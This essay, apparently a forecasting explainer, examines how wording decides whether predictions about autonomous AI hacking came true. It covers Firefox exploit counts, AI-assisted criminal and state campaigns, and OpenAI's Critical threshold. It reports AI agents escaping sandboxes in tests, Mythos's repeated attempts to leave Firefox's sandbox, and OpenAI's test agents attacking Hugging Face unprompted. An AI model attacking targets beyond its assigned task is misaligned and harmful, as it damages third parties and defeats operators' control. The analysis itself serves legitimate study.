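Anthropic has tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on several rungs of the ladder. The first three rows below concern Firefox. The last two come from a test in which the models had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Anthropic graded the worst crash on five levels.

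| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found in Firefox | 22 | 271 |
| Of these, rated high by Mozilla | 14 | 180 |
| Successful attempts at exploiting Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Crashes at the two lowest levels | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at the top level, with full control of what the program does next | 0 | 10 |

The number of vulnerabilities found in Firefox rose twelvefold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but the change of model was not the only cause. Opus 4.6 found its 22 in two weeks with Anthropic's researchers. By the time Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla had built its own harness, run it on many machines at once and adjusted it with the engineers who were fixing the bugs. But people and older models had already removed some of the easier flaws, which made it harder for Mythos Preview to find more.

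The 271 bugs are also hard to find in the public record. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, and it filed 316 of them for Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers. Measuring AI progress by counting CVEs would therefore miss nearly all of it.

The gap in exploitation is much wider. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment. These are counts of successful attempts, not separate flaws, and all the flaws involved already had patches. The target was a copy of the part of Firefox that handles web pages, running without its usual sandbox. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that Mythos Preview can write working exploits, but weaker evidence that it could take over Firefox on someone's laptop.

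Mozilla says that a single high or critical bug usually isn't enough for a complete attack, because the attacker is still stuck in the sandbox. Several of the bugs it has published from this work are ways out of the sandbox, but they assume the attacker has already taken control inside it, so a complete attack would also need a bug that gives the attacker that control. Mythos Preview has managed a complete attack at least once, by combining four vulnerabilities in a browser that Carlini and colleagues don't name. Mozilla's logs also contain many attempts by the model to leave the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before, but Mozilla had hardened Firefox's design against that route, and all of them failed.

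The crash test is a fairer comparison of the two models because both had the same targets and one try at each. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 never gained full control, while Mythos Preview did so ten times in about 7,000 tries. That success rate is low, but an attacker may need only one success.

### An exploit that criminals may never have used

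The zero-day exploit that Google attributed to criminals in May 2026 was a script for bypassing two-factor authentication, the second check that many websites make after a password. It worked against a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, but only if the attacker already had a valid username and password.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says with high confidence that the criminals used an AI model to help both find the flaw and build an exploit for it. The script was full of tutorial-style comments, had tidy textbook formatting, and included a CVSS score that a model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a criminal could have noticed it and asked a chatbot to write the code.

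Google's argument that AI found this flaw rests partly on the type of flaw it is. A programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Fuzzers are bad at finding such contradictions because they don't cause crashes, whereas language models are good at finding them. But people who read code carefully also find flaws like this. AI may well have found this one, though Google's published evidence doesn't rule out that a person did.

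It is also unclear whether the exploit ever worked against real targets. Google may have stopped the criminals before they could use it widely, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in their implementation had probably interfered with it. An exploit that works on its author's test copy can still fail on other people's servers, which have different software versions and settings, so a "working" exploit could have been useless for the planned campaign.

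Google's announcement was a first for criminals' use of AI, but Google didn't claim that the AI had acted autonomously. The word "support" could describe a model that found the flaw alone after one prompt or one that answered a criminal's questions for a month. Google didn't name the model, which it believed was not its own Gemini. It also didn't describe the prompts, so readers can't tell from the announcement how much of the work the criminals did themselves.

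### Seven months ahead at exploitation

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation, based on an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The trend line runs through the scores of models released since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. This interval overlaps with the one for Mythos Preview, so the index alone is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend than of how far it was ahead of GPT-5.5.

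Some sceptics had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI's explanation is that testers had sometimes used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the older benchmarks were also too close to solved to distinguish between two strong models.

Epoch AI called the gain in discovery unclear. The best models had already nearly maxed out every suitable benchmark it could find, and extra spending may explain the rise in disclosed vulnerabilities. The gain could have been large, but nobody had measured it properly. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter. Garrity's figures suggest that it still had plenty of room to improve at judging severity.

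An AI can pass one of these milestones without the other because finding a flaw and exploiting it have different requirements. A search for flaws can succeed even if most runs fail, as Heelan's experiment with o3 did. An exploit usually needs many steps to work together, and any of the system's defences can stop it. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere Anthropic looked, but it almost never succeeded in writing exploits without help. Anthropic reports that every model tested on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws it was given, but only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the sandbox around Chrome's JavaScript engine.

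An AI could also become much better at exploiting flaws without ever having found a zero-day. Either ExploitBench or exploit_agent could show such an advance, because both start from flaws that somebody else found.

However, finding flaws and exploiting them are complementary skills. When a model exploits a suspected flaw, it shows that the flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised so few false alarms. An AI that writes better exploits than its predecessor can therefore be more useful to maintainers even if it finds no more flaws.

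## How the wording of a forecast decides whether it came true

Early in 2026, people betting on whether an AI agent would discover a new vulnerability by the end of the year put the chance at about 50%. Google's Big Sleep had already found its first one in 2024, and another, CVE-2025-6965, became public in July 2025, according to *Frontier AI for Vulnerability Discovery*. The bettors may well have known this, but they couldn't be sure what an AI had to do, or what somebody had to write about it afterwards, for it to count as the discoverer.

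### A market about who gets the credit

People bet play money on the website Manifold on the question *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability*. For the answer to be yes, a CVE report published before 1 January 2027 had to credit an AI agent with autonomously discovering a new vulnerability. The flaw had to be in a real, deployed system, and the AI had to find it through its own analysis, not just assist a person.

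The rules also exclude automated scanners without AI reasoning, "AI coding assistants" and "known-pattern tools". Taken literally, these terms exclude more than the creator probably intended. Claude Code is a coding assistant, so a flaw a model found while running in Claude Code wouldn't count, however little human help the model had. "Known-pattern" might rule out Big Sleep's 2024 find, because its developers gave it a recent change to SQLite and asked it to look for related problems.

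The requirement for credit in a CVE report is harder to apply. The organisation publishing a CVE entry can fill in an optional credits field, which can list somebody as the finder or the reporter, among other roles, and can also list a tool. Suppose an agent finds Album's caption flaw without help and a researcher sends in the report. The entry might name the researcher as finder, name the agent as a tool, or credit nobody. The agent did the same work in each case, but only an entry that named it as the finder would clearly satisfy the original rule.

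Terminator2, the account that created the market, bought a small amount of yes at 49% and wrote that the capability was nearly there and that the question was about "attribution norms more than capability". Another user asked whether a discovery would count if the human reporting it clearly credited the agent. Under a clarification added to the rules on 14 February 2026, the AI must demonstrably have done the core discovery work, but a person may file the CVE report, and a blog post or paper is enough evidence.

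The clarification made a yes much easier to reach. Two and a half weeks earlier, *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) had reported that AISLE's system found all 12 vulnerabilities in a new OpenSSL security release, with people choosing the targets and overseeing the system but not finding the vulnerabilities themselves. That seems to meet the clarified rules. The rules set a deadline but no starting date, so the flaw Big Sleep found in July 2025 may qualify too. If it does, the conditions for a yes had already been met when Terminator2 bought at 49%.

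In April 2026 the market was still open and the price was 90%. The remaining 10% doesn't necessarily reflect doubt about AI, since only 17 people had traded and anyone who bought at 90% would have had to wait until January to gain a little play money. The market should resolve yes under the clarified wording.

### How a price can mix two readings

When a question has a strict reading and a loose one, the chance that it resolves yes is

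p = w × p(strict) + (1 − w) × p(loose)

where w is the chance that whoever decides the answer applies the strict reading, p(strict) is the chance of a yes under that reading, and p(loose) is the chance of a yes under the other.

Suppose the question is "Will an AI autonomously find a vulnerability in Album this year?" Everybody knows that an agent found the caption flaw in March and that its operator checked the report before sending it. If "autonomously" allows a human check afterwards, the answer is yes, so p(loose) is 1. If it doesn't, only another discovery could qualify, and a forecaster who is sure there won't be one sets p(strict) to 0. If the forecaster thinks the two readings are equally likely, w is 0.5 and p is 50%. Under the Brier score, this forecaster scores 0.25 whichever way the question resolves, the same as somebody who knows nothing about Album and answers 50%.

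If the question's author then announces that checking is fine, w might drop only to 0.1, because the author could change course again. The forecast rises to 90% even though the forecaster has learnt nothing new about AI. Manifold's price rose from 49% to 90% between the creator's purchase and April. Traders could have caused that rise just by changing their minds about the rules. But Anthropic also announced Mythos Preview in April, so some traders may have been reacting to new discoveries, and we can't separate the two explanations using the price alone.

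Two more markets would help, one with an explicitly strict wording and one with an explicitly loose one. Rearranging the formula gives

w = (p(loose) − p) / (p(loose) − p(strict))

If the loose market stands at 95%, the strict one at 25% and the vague one at 60%, then w is (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25), or 50%. This works only if similar people trade in all three markets and none is so small that one bet moves the price. w may also depend on events. For example, a judge who has just watched an agent find a hundred flaws may be more willing to overlook the person who checked them.

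### "The bulk of the intellectual work"

*400-point pwn solved by an LLM by 2025* was a question about hacking contests. "Pwn" puzzles require writing an exploit, and the hardest ones are typically worth about 400 points in the contests that qualify teams for the DEF CON hacking convention. The answer would be yes if somebody got a language model to do "the bulk of the intellectual work".

The question's author set unusually careful rules for some kinds of help. The model could direct a debugger or a mathematical solver, since it can't run programs by itself. A solution produced after the contest could count if somebody could plausibly have managed it within the 48 hours. But a solution wouldn't count if a person supplied most of the insight through careful prompting.

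"Bulk" is still hard to apply. Suppose a puzzle needs four ideas: spotting a buffer overflow, learning where the program keeps its data, getting round a defence, and taking control. The model has three of them, and a person supplies the way round the defence. The model did 75% of the intellectual work if each idea counts equally. But the defence may be the reason the puzzle is worth 400 points and not 100, and the model would have failed without the person's hint. It is also unclear how to count a way round the defence that comes from a harness somebody wrote a year earlier, since the author excluded insight that arrives through prompting.

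The market stood at 47% with five traders. They may have doubted the model or been unsure how the author would judge "bulk", but with so few traders, the figure could also reflect who happened to bet last.

Manifold's *Will GPT-5.3-Codex (or successor) independently fix a critical security vulnerability* was about flaws in the model's own code or training infrastructure, and it defined more of its terms. "Independently" required the model to detect the flaw through its own analysis and to write and apply a fix without human direction. "Critical" required a CVSS score of at least 9.0, or a flaw that lets an attacker run commands remotely, gain extra privileges or steal data. These alternatives make the score requirement much weaker. If Album's caption flaw gives full control but only an administrator can add captions, it scores 7.2, yet it would still count as critical because it runs the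 attacker's commands. The market's price of 10% is also hard to interpret as a forecast about ability, because OpenAI could have seen its model do all this without disclosing it.

### When a label is enough

A question from the research institute RAND illustrates the opposite approach, in which other people's descriptions decide whether AI played a big enough part. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. An attack had to meet three conditions:

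1. It used AI in a substantial way. Credible reporting that called it "AI-enabled", "AI-assisted" or something similar was enough.
2. A government, a major security company or a similar body attributed it to a state or a state-linked group.
3. It measurably disrupted critical infrastructure, for example by causing an outage of at least two hours.

The first condition doesn't test autonomy. If spies used a chatbot to polish a phishing email and then shut down a hospital's computers by hand, the condition would be met once a reputable newspaper called the attack AI-assisted. This is a reasonable rule for a question about states' use of AI, and it means the judge doesn't have to estimate percentages.

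Reports also tend to simplify the claims they repeat. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in GTG-1002's espionage campaign, while people approved the main steps. RAND's background text applies that figure to the whole campaign and says the AI acted "autonomously". *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) keeps the word "tactical" but also uses "autonomously", and it says the AI carried out those operations against about 30 targets, although Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) says ARTEMIS "autonomously found bugs" on a university network, although a researcher watched every agent and could stop it. None of these summaries is outrageous, but anyone who resolved a forecast by looking for the word "autonomously" would count all three as a yes.

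The RAND question resolved no, and its 67 forecasters had finished at a probability of 4%. RAND didn't publish which condition had failed. GTG-1002's campaign would have met the first two conditions and failed the third, because the rules exclude espionage that doesn't disrupt anything. The 4% could come from very different beliefs. One forecaster might have given a disruptive state attack a 5% chance and put the chance that reporters would link it to AI at 80%. Another might have said 50% and 8%. Both arrive at 4% and get the same excellent Brier score of 0.0016, despite disagreeing widely about how much states use AI.

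The disruption condition is also unclear, because its examples of disruption include losses of more than $1 million, but it excludes data breaches without operational disruption. A data theft that cost a bank $2 million and interrupted no operations would seem to fit both the example and the exclusion.

A high damage threshold can make the AI part of a question nearly irrelevant. On the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025 (*Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B...*). Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and the answer was no. Cyberattacks rarely do that much damage to infrastructure, so the outcome is weak evidence about AI. Metaculus listed a question with no damage threshold on the page for another of their questions,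 *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property...*. It asked whether an AI would be reported to have "independently gained unauthorized access" to another computer system before 2033, and forecasters gave it a 95% chance. OpenAI's agents probably met that condition when they attacked Hugging Face.

### What "advanced" excludes

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre publishes forecasts without criteria for deciding whether they came true. In May 2025, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would need to stay in the loop. On British intelligence analysts' scale, "unlikely" means roughly a 25 to 35% chance.

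Whether such an attack happened depends largely on what "advanced" means. The assessment's glossary defines vulnerabilities, zero-days and frontier AI, but not this word. The NCSC needed "advanced" or a similar qualification because the Slammer worm, 22 years before the forecast, was fully automated and went from first contact to infection by itself.

If "advanced" refers to the attacker, the standard is very hard to meet. The same assessment predicts that only highly capable states will be able to use AI's full potential in "advanced cyber operations", so a criminal's attack might not count, however well it worked. GTG-1002 was probably state-sponsored, but people approved its main steps.

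If the word refers to technique, JADEPUFFER doesn't qualify because it relied on a well-known flaw. Google's exploit_agent is a borderline case because it wrote its own exploits but had patches to guide it.

If the word refers to the target, AISI's Zero Energy range is relevant, since the NCSC itself reviewed the design of that hardened network and two models have since solved it. Nobody attacked a real organisation there, but the NCSC's sentence is about the "development" of such attacks, which doesn't require using them on anyone.

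The attack on Hugging Face is the closest match to what the NCSC called unlikely. It used unknown vulnerabilities against a real company, with no skilled person in the loop. No hostile actor launched it, and the assessment as a whole can fairly be read as covering only threats from hostile actors, but the forecast sentence itself has no such limit. The unlikely event therefore probably happened in July 2026. This doesn't prove that the NCSC judged badly, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often.

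The word "advanced" caused a similar problem in an earlier forecast. In January 2024, NCSC wrote that "more advanced uses" of AI in cyber operations were unlikely before 2025. Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite about two months before that year began. The forecast still holds, because Google is a defender and finding one flaw is not an operation, but it would have been useful to know beforehand whether a finding like this would count.

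"To 2027" is also unclear, because it could mean up to the start or the end of that year. The NCSC counts a flaw as a zero-day until a fix is out, so by its definition Album's caption flaw was a zero-day until June.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

AI companies' rules for deciding when a model has become dangerous are much like the resolution criteria for a forecast. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

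On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had become the first model to meet this threshold. A model has to satisfy either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many critical systems that are hardened and in real use.
- It can devise new strategies for end-to-end attacks on hardened targets and carry them out "given only a high level desired goal".

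The announcement also paraphrases the threshold in much looser terms, describing a model that can do the first of these things "without a person guiding each step". If a person stepped in five times during a thousand steps, the run would break the "without human intervention" rule but still fit the paraphrase. The 2025 text specified a "tool-augmented" model for the first condition. The 2026 restatement drops that phrase, though the paraphrase includes "with the right tools and access". Under either version, help from a harness doesn't count against the model.

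The published evidence for the first condition is impressive but doesn't clearly meet its exact terms. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. Those are two systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how many count as "many" or how much the experts helped. The phrase "all severity levels" is also odd, because taken literally it requires exploits for trivial flaws as well as serious ones.

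OpenAI may have relied on results it didn't publish. The second condition may be easier to defend, since the Zero Energy results fit it fairly well and AISI said they supported the rating. What counts as a "novel" strategy or as "hardened" is still a matter of judgement.

A model can find zero-days without reaching OpenAI's Critical level. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded Astra, discovered several new zero-days in real targets, including widely used software and mobile devices. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 below Critical because in testing it could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. A forecast that AI would find real zero-days would therefore have come true with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a forecast of a Critical model would not have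 come true until Astra.

When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the cyber threshold for High "pretty vague" and said that Critical, the next level up, "sounds extremely high". Less than 17 months later, OpenAI declared that a model had reached Critical. A lenient reading of the threshold could explain some of this, but not all of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished.

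OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and the firm finding came on 1 September. The answer to "Will OpenAI find that a model is Critical before 1 September 2026?" is therefore no, by one day. The answer to "Will OpenAI treat a model as Critical before 1 September 2026?" is arguably yes, because the company had already tightened its security controls and paused work on Astra that didn't meet them. Forecasts about the next model may be judged by different rules, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework.

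A loose reading often makes sense for a safety threshold, though it would be annoying in a betting market. OpenAI loses some time and money if it wrongly calls a model Critical, but it may release something dangerous with weak protections if it wrongly decides that "many" means more than two. The obligation to "halt" raises a separate question. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development, and it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Whether that counts as halting depends on whether OpenAI had already specified the safeguards the framework requires, and OpenAI judged that itself too.

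### Was AI 2027 early, late or on time?

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, superhuman AI arrives within about three years. The section on late 2025 describes a fictional model, Agent-1, whose training in coding and web browsing also makes it "a good hacker". FutureSearch (2026) matched this passage to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. By that comparison, the prediction came true a few months late.

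An independent tracker that follows 53 of the scenario's predictions matched Mythos Preview to Agent-2, a later fictional model from early 2027, and so concluded that the real event came about a year early. Both comparisons are defensible, because Mythos Preview is plainly a good hacker and may be good enough to stand in for Agent-2. But "a good hacker" is so loose a description that an earlier system might also have fit it. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) reports that XBOW's system reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025 after submitting more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. If that counts, the prediction for late 2025 came true a few months early.

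The scenario's supplement on security, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), is much easier to check. It measures a task's length by how long a top professional team of five would take, and defines a model's "hacking horizon" as the length at which the model succeeds half the time for no more than the team would cost. Dean forecast that the leading company's best model would have a horizon of 50 minutes in December 2025, 5 hours in December 2026 and 24 hours in April 2027.

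AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take one person 20 hours, so five people who divided the work perfectly would need four hours. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, which suggests a horizon of about four hours on that network, close to Dean's figure for December 2026. So the model was probably ahead of Dean's schedule by less than a year. This check is rough, because one undefended network isn't a fair sample of hacking tasks and five people rarely divide work perfectly, but readers can dispute specific numbers in it.

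Some graders avoid choosing between a hit and a miss by awarding partial credit. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades its own forecasts from the year before, including one that an attack using deepfakes or agents would trigger the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security. That forecast got a "partial" because AI risks had reached the UN Security Council, although the report couldn't establish that any attack had triggered an emergency debate. A strict grader would have called it a miss. Of the ten forecasts graded in 2026, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses, so the success rate is 20% if partials count for nothing and 45% if each counts as half. The report now predicts that "an AI-led cyberattack" will steal a leading company's most advanced model in 2027, and "led" is vague enough that this forecast could easily end up as another partial.

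### The same events under five wordings

The table tests eight events against five possible wordings of "AI can hack on its own":

- **A:** An AI finds a new flaw in real software.
- **B:** An AI does the core work of finding a new flaw that gets a CVE (roughly the clarified Manifold rule).
- **C:** An AI does most of the work in an unauthorised break-in.
- **D:** An AI breaks into a live target, and nobody has to approve anything during the run.
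- **E:** An AI, undirected, uses a zero-day against a live target.

"Disputed" includes cases that the public evidence doesn't settle. "No" means only that nothing public shows that the event qualifies.

| Event | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw, October 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| XBOW tops HackerOne's US leaderboard, June 2025 | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed | No |
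| Big Sleep's SQLite flaw with a CVE, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GTG-1002's espionage, September 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| ARTEMIS on a university network, December 2025 | No | No | No | Disputed | No |
| JADEPUFFER ransomware, June 2026 | No | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
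| **First clear yes** | **October 2024** | **July 2025** | **September 2025** | **July 2026** | **July 2026** |

(The dates for ARTEMIS and exploit_agent are when they became public.)

The first case that clearly meets wording E came 21 months after the first that clearly meets wording A. Someone who predicted in 2024 that AI would hack on its own "by the end of 2025" was right under wordings A, B and C but wrong under D and E.

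Several of these dates would change if the wording changed slightly. The date for wording A could move back to August 2024, when a system in the semi-final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found a flaw in SQLite that nobody had planted, though the systems in that contest also used older tools. If "an AI" includes Mayhem, the date moves back to 2018 or earlier. The date for wording B could move to May 2025 if Heelan's experiment counts, but o3 had no tools, and Heelan supplied the code and did the checking.

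Whether XBOW and ARTEMIS meet wording D is disputed because they tested live systems with permission. If "breaks into" covers a penetration test, wording D could have first come true in June 2025. The university's staff also let some of ARTEMIS's suspicious actions through, which may count as approval during the run. Whether JADEPUFFER meets wording D is disputed because Sysdig never saw how its operator had set up the agent.

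Whether wording E came true depends on what "undirected" means. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. But OpenAI had asked them to exploit software and had reduced their safeguards for the test. If "undirected" means that nobody had asked the agents to hack anything, wording E did not clearly come true.

An event can fail a strict wording and still be dangerous. For example, exploit_agent fails wording E because it used known vulnerabilities against websites that had not installed patches, but such attacks can still harm the websites' owners.

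### What to settle before anyone bets

Here is a question about Album that settles most of these points in advance:

*Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will a system built on a language model find a vulnerability in Album that its maintainers did not know about? People may choose Album, build the harness, and write a prompt that names no file and no type of flaw. They may check the results afterwards, but may take no part in between. At least half of the reports from the run must describe real flaws. The operators must publish the prompt and a log of the run, and the maintainers must confirm the flaw by 31 March 2028. Otherwise the answer is no.*

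The phrase "built on a language model" excludes Mayhem, and the starting date excludes flaws that an AI found before anyone placed a bet. The rule about prompts excludes a repeat of Heelan's first experiment. The requirement for half the reports to be right excludes an AI that flags every line. The later deadline for confirmation makes it less likely that a correct forecast will be judged wrong because maintainers were slow. "Did not know about" refers only to what the maintainers knew, so the flaw still counts if a spy agency found it in 2023.

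A question about break-ins would need different rules. Its author would have to decide whether the target must be live, whether the owner's consent matters, which approvals are allowed, and whether the AI must do anything after getting in. The author should also say whose account of the break-in to accept, and whether the word of the company that built the AI is enough if there is no other source.

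Even the Album question has gaps. The prompt may name no flaws, but the model can still read about buffer overflows if the harness contains a list of typical flaws. Another rule could ban such lists, but each new rule makes it more likely that the question will exclude a result people would have wanted to count. For example, an agent might find twenty serious flaws in Album in a single run and fail because only 45% of its reports were right, or because the operators refused to publish their log.

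Real events have also fallen outside reasonable rules. A count of CVEs would have missed nearly all the bugs that Mozilla grouped together in Firefox 150. A question about attacks by criminals or states would have excluded the attack on Hugging Face, which a company's own test agents carried out. In 2025 few people would have thought to include that possibility, and a long list of precise conditions would have made it harder to add later.

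Deliberately loose wording can work better when something unexpected happens. Manifold's *Stephen Casper* question, named after an AI safety researcher, is whether a system with "comparable cyber capabilities" to Mythos will be widely available by the end of 2026. Its probability stood at 90%. The answer depends largely on expert opinion, and experts can consider a model that nobody had heard of when the question opened. But they may disagree about "widely available", since OpenAI planned to sell Astra to the public while restricting its most advanced cyber abilities to approved users.

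Asking several questions is therefore better than searching for one perfect wording. A question writer could post wordings like A to E as separate questions, each with strict rules, and add one loosely worded question for a named panel to judge. The strict questions would give a date for each milestone. Comparing their prices with the loose question's price would also give some idea of which milestone people have in mind when they talk about AI hacking on its own.
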